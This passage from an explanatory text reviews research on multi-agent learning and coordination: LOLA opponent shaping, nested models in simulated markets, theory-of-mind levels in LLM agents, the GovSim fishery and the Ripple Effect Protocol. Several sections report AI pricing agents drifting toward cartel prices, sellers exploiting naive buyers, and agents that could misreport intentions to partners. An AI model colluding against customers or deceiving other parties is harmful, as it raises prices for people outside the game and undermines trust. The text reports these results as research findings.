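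LOLA worked best when each agent could read the exact numbers that determined its partner's play. Foerster and colleagues also tested it in a game in which two agents collect coins, and each loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of its colour. Naive learners took coins indiscriminately. LOLA learners took their own colour about 80% of the time when they could read each other's numbers, but only about 60% when they had to infer them from observed moves. Measured against an even split, the learners that had to infer the numbers improved about a third as much.

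Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma harms no one outside the game, but cooperation between sellers would raise prices for their customers. The two sellers in the section on pricing software had weekly sales of $120 - 2p_i + p_j$ and a competitive price of 40 dollars. For them, the naive part of the rule is proportional to $120 - 4p_i + p_j$, and the LOLA part adds $\eta p_i$. Two LOLA sellers therefore settle at a price of $120/(3-\eta)$, which is 48 dollars if $\eta$ is 0.5 and the cartel price of 60 dollars if $\eta$ is 1. The older pricing programs that looked ahead also raised prices for customers.

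### Later corrections

LOLA assumes its partner is a naive learner, so two LOLA learners are wrong about each other. *COLA* (2022) calls their behaviour "arrogant" because each expects to shape its partner's learning without having to adapt to being shaped. LOLA learners can also move away from an outcome where naive learners would stay, as the two sellers move away from the price of 40 dollars.

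That can backfire if only one seller uses LOLA. With $\eta$ at 0.5, that seller charges about 46.15 dollars and its naive rival charges 41.54. The LOLA seller takes in 3,195 dollars, slightly less than the 3,200 it would have taken in at 40, while the rival takes in 3,451. The LOLA seller acts as if its rival will add 50 cents for every dollar it adds, but the naive rival adds only 25. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) traces LOLA's failures to this kind of overreach, in which agents push ahead and count on the opponent to respond.

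Its remedy, as *LOQA* (2024) summarises it, is to blend LOLA with a more cautious method that has strong guarantees of converging. *COLA* tries to remove the false assumption, so that each agent's model of the other's learning matches how the other learns.

Adding a level of reasoning did not help. Foerster and colleagues tested a second-order LOLA learner, which assumes that its partner uses ordinary LOLA. Even when that assumption was correct, the second-order learner lost 1.17 points a round and its partner lost 1.14, while two ordinary LOLA learners playing each other lost 1.04 each.

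### How deeply a seller should model its market

Vidal and Durfee (1998), in *Learning Nested Agent Models in an Information Economy*, tested levels of reasoning in a simulated market where sellers could cheat. Each run had eight sellers, five buyers and 10,000 auctions, and they repeated each version 100 times. A good of quality $q$ cost the seller $q$ to supply, and the buyer gained $3q$ minus the price but learned the quality only after paying.

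Level-0 sellers learned from their own profits which prices worked. Level-1 sellers also recorded what their rivals bid and what buyers accepted. Level-2 sellers treated the others as level-1 reasoners and predicted what they would do.

How much a seller gained by moving from level 0 to level 1 depended on the market. When all sellers offered the same quality, prices settled and a level-1 seller had no advantage over level-0 rivals. When quality differed, prices kept changing, and the more often they changed, the more auctions the level-1 seller won. It could copy the changes it saw, while level-0 sellers had to discover them by losing sales.

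The advantage shrank as more sellers acquired it. Once more than four sellers were at level 1, a level-0 seller with the same quality earned more than they did. Level-0 buyers knew only prices, so low-quality sellers could charge them as much as high-quality ones. At a price of 9, a buyer gained 15 from a good of quality 8 but lost 3 on one of quality 2. Level-1 buyers remembered which seller had supplied what and bought from the best. The level-1 seller did worse against these buyers than a similar level-0 seller, because it wrongly took them to be naive and raised its price.

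In this experiment, better models helped sellers take advantage of buyers, who clearly lost until they had models of their own. The experiment provides weaker evidence on whether each further level of modeling helps less than the one before, because it stopped at level 2. The seller at that level won an overwhelming share of auctions, but Vidal and Durfee had given it perfect models of everyone else.

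### Partners who think equally far ahead

Two agents that want to cooperate can fail because they reason to the same depth. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, had pairs of Llama 3.3 70B agents choose between A and B for 15 rounds. In each round, both earned 5 points if their choices differed and nothing if they matched. They could not talk, and each saw only the other's previous choice.

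Suppose both agents have just chosen A. A level-0 agent responds to what it saw and switches to B, so two level-0 agents both switch and fail again. A level-1 agent expects its partner to switch and stays with A, so two level-1 agents both stay and also fail. If one agent is at level 0 and the other at level 1, the first switches, the second stays, and they succeed in every later round.

Mu and colleagues found the same pattern in two harder tasks. In one, two agents had to pass each other in a narrow maze, and in the other they had to cook and deliver a soup in a small kitchen. Failed attempts count as 30 steps in the maze and 100 in the kitchen.

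| Pair | Points in the choice game (maximum 75) | Steps in the maze | Steps in the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 and level 0 | 0 | 30.0 | 100.0 |
| Level 1 and level 1 | 0 | 30.0 | 96.4 |
| Level 2 and level 2 | 0 | 30.0 | 83.5 |
| Level 0 and level 1 | 75 | 8.1 | 44.2 |
| Level 1 and level 2 | 75 | 7.1 | 48.9 |
| Two adaptive agents, picking the best record | 0 | 27.2 | 51.2 |
| Two adaptive agents, weighted random pick | 68.2 | 8.6 | 50.5 |

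The adaptive agents had to infer their partner's level during play. Before each move, an agent predicted what a partner at level 0, 1 or 2 would do, and afterwards it checked which predictions were right. One version always assumed the partner was at the level with the fewest errors so far. The other gave each level a weight, cut that weight to about 37% of its value after every error, and drew a level at random according to the weights.

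With a fixed partner, either version did nearly as well as an agent that already had the right level. With a level-1 partner, for instance, the first version lost one round and then coordinated in the other 14. But when two copies of that version were paired in the choice game, they drew the same conclusion from the same record and never coordinated. The random draw let the second version get out of this pattern.

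Two agents that flipped coins would have averaged 37.5 points in the choice game. All the equal pairs in the table scored lower, so they would have done better on average by choosing at random than by reasoning. Flipping a coin, like using a random delay for car chargers, doesn't require modelling other agents.

Levels also mattered less when clashes were easier to avoid. Mu and colleagues added a third option to the choice game, so two of the three choices avoided a clash, and made the model's answers more random. Two level-1 agents then scored 54 points, while a level-1 and a level-2 agent, supposedly well matched, scored 46 or 61 depending on which was Player 1. Random choice would have scored 50. Within each game, every pair had the same model, payoffs and shared goal, so in the original tasks the difference between pairs does come from prediction. A single message saying "I take A" would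 also have solved the choice game, but the rules did not allow it.

### Asking agents to think about the others

Mu and colleagues built each level of reasoning into the agents' software. A simpler approach is to ask for that reasoning in the prompt. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) gave groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents a guessing game. Each agent proposed a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. After each round the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They didn't know the size of the group or what the others had guessed.

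Agents that think alike cannot solve this unless they are lucky. If the target is 137 and all ten agents always guess the same number as each other, their total is always a multiple of ten. They guess 13 and are too low, then guess 14 and are too high, and keep alternating. To reach 137, some of them have to guess 13 while others guess 14.

Riedl compared three prompts, with 200 groups for each. The first explained the game and recommended starting from the middle of the remaining range. The second added a different invented personality for each agent. The third kept the personalities and added an instruction to think about what others might guess and adjust one's own guess to complement the group.

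Under the third prompt, agents took on more distinct roles, and the current guesses of three agents together helped predict the group's next error, which they did not do under the other two prompts. But GPT-4.1's success rate did not differ significantly among the three prompts. Results for other models, with 100 groups for each prompt, suggest that the personalities had more effect than the request to consider others.

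| Model | Plain prompt | With personalities | With personalities and a request to consider others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

With samples of this size, a gap of less than about 13 points could easily be chance. The gains from adding personalities to Gemini and Qwen3 were larger than that, but none of the gains from adding the request were. It didn't matter which personalities a group had, so they probably helped mainly by making the agents differ from one another. In earlier tests with GPT-4.1, making the answers more random also raised the odds of success.

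The agents had little information for modeling one another, since "too high" fits many combinations of guesses. The request may also have been too weak, because the prompt described thinking about others as a secondary approach. Riedl estimates that the request indirectly raised success by about 3 percentage points by making the agents' guesses more complementary, but the margin of error reaches zero.

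Some Qwen3 agents got stuck reasoning about the others, repeatedly trying to work out whether a puzzling result came from their own guess or from changes in the others' guesses. Riedl had to add a line telling them to repeat their last guess if they found themselves reconsidering it more than once. One agent reached an answer on its own by adopting a deliberate simplification: "I think we must assume others are constant."

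### A shared fishery

Agents can also be prompted to consider what would happen if everybody acted the same way. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of prompt in GovSim, a simulation in which five language-model agents share a resource for 12 months. In the fishery version, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents decide privately how much to catch, see what everyone caught, and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock is gone for good.

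Even a selfish agent catches more by showing restraint if the others do too. Each of the five agents can catch 10 tons a month, or 120 over the year. If one of them takes 20 tons in the first month, 40 remain and the stock recovers only to 80, which supports 8 tons each from then on. If all five keep to that, the greedy agent ends the year with 108. But an agent that expects the others to empty the lake does best to take as much as it can, and if all five expect this, they will empty it.

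Most of the models tested emptied the lake in the first month or soon after. GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource going for the full year in 53% of runs across the fishery and two similar settings. Piatti and colleagues then added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the following month. On average, the resource lasted four months longer, and each agent collected 29 more units.

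The sentence prompted agents to think about one another, but it also stated the sustainable amount, which many models couldn't work out themselves. When asked how much to harvest without any discussion, these models chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. The result therefore fits agents that lacked the arithmetic at least as well as agents that lacked theory of mind. Testing one prompt that gives only the number and another that asks only "what if everybody does that?" would show which part helped.

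Communication also helped. When Piatti and colleagues removed the discussions for the four best models, over-use rose by about 22%. Conflicting goals could undo much of the benefit. In a separate test without the added sentence, four GPT-4o agents were joined by a newcomer told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53% to 33%, and the average catch fell by almost half.

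*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery experiment with three runs per setting. Large models preserved the stock with or without the extra sentence, while smaller ones failed without it. In mixed groups, strong models could lead weaker ones to hold back. A prompt about other agents need not be the cause, since the strong models could say in the discussion how much to catch.

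These results come from models released by the end of 2024, and later models may no longer need the sentence. Researchers still use the simulation for harder questions. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) examines whether agents in a GovSim commons can change their own rules as the resource runs out. The closest evidence from newer models comes from the shared food orders in the previous section, where written house rules helped Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, but they still did worse than a single agent.

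The fishery has no customers, though people who buy fish would presumably gain from a stock that lasts. In a market, asking what would happen if everyone did the same can instead hurt buyers. A seller that asks this about cutting prices will conclude that nobody should, as did the agent that warned its competitors about a price war.

### Sharing how a decision would change

A system can have agents tell one another how they would react, instead of leaving them to guess. In *Ripple Effect Protocol* (Chopra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), each agent sends its neighbours its decision and a sensitivity, which is a short statement of how that decision would change if conditions changed. For example, a firm might order 120 units and add that it would order 15 more if demand rose by 10%.

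The pig farmers show why this can be worth more than the decision alone. In the damped market, where the price is 100 minus output, farmers who expect 70 dollars plan to produce 66 units. If they announce only this plan, the next round of plans overshoots in the other direction. Suppose they add that they would produce 0.8 units less for every dollar the price falls. Then anyone can solve

$$P = 100 - \big(66 + 0.8\,(P - 70)\big),$$

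which gives the equilibrium price of 50 at once. The same calculation works in the explosive market, where the plan is 75 units and the slope 1.25.

The protocol does something looser than solving an equation. Each agent $i$ keeps a few coordination variables $\theta_i$, such as a target for its stock, and updates them every round from the sensitivities $s_j$ of its neighbours $N_i$:

$$\theta_i^{t+1} = \theta_i^{t} + \underset{j \in N_i}{\mathrm{Agg}}\,(s_j^{t})$$

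$\mathrm{Agg}$ is either a numerical rule, such as an average, or a language model that condenses written statements into an adjustment. The new values guide the agent's next decision. If the group has to agree, the protocol takes the median of all the agents' values.

Chopra and colleagues compared this with agents that sent each other their decisions and reasons in ordinary text. All the agents ran on Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, and each setting had three to five trials.

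| Task | Ordinary messages | Ripple Effect Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Beer Game, total cost over 20 rounds after demand doubles | 7,300 dollars | 4,251 dollars |
| Beer Game, rounds until orders settle | more than 10 | 3 to 4 |
| Agreeing on a film outing, 20 agents | at most 35% agree | 70 to 75% agree |
| Fishing companies, sustainability after 8 seasons | – | 25% higher |

In the Beer Game, written sensitivities did somewhat better than numerical ones, which led to a cost of $4,680. The 42% saving is larger than the 7 to 38% that other language-model agents saved by seeing current customer demand, but the games and models differ too much for a direct comparison. A sensitivity could also keep a wholesaler from mistaking a one-off restocking order for weekly demand, because the retailer could say how much it would order after that.

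Chopra and colleagues attribute the improvement solely to the sensitivities, because the model, the network and the message system were the same in both versions. But the protocol also gave agents explicit variables to guide their decisions, such as target stock levels in the Beer Game and sustainable quotas in the fishing task. Such a quota resembles the number that Piatti and colleagues put into their prompt. Testing a version with shared targets but no sensitivities would show how much each part contributed.

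The fishing task had 12 companies with competing interests. With the protocol, the fish population was 29% healthier by the study's measure, and the companies avoided the 2.5% loss made by companies without it. The stock still collapsed, but it stayed above the level needed for survival two seasons longer.

Most of the improvement here came from communication, which depends on agents telling the truth, as Chopra and colleagues assume they do. In the Beer Game nobody gains by misleading a teammate, but a fishing company could promise to hold back if others did and then send out its whole fleet. Ten retailers competing for 80 cases would overstate their sensitivities for the same reason they inflate their orders. Even honest messages could harm outsiders, as when a seller tells its rivals that it will keep its price at 60 dollars as long as they do. The researchers plan to make the protocol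 withstand agents that misreport, which would protect members of the group from one another but not their customers from the group.
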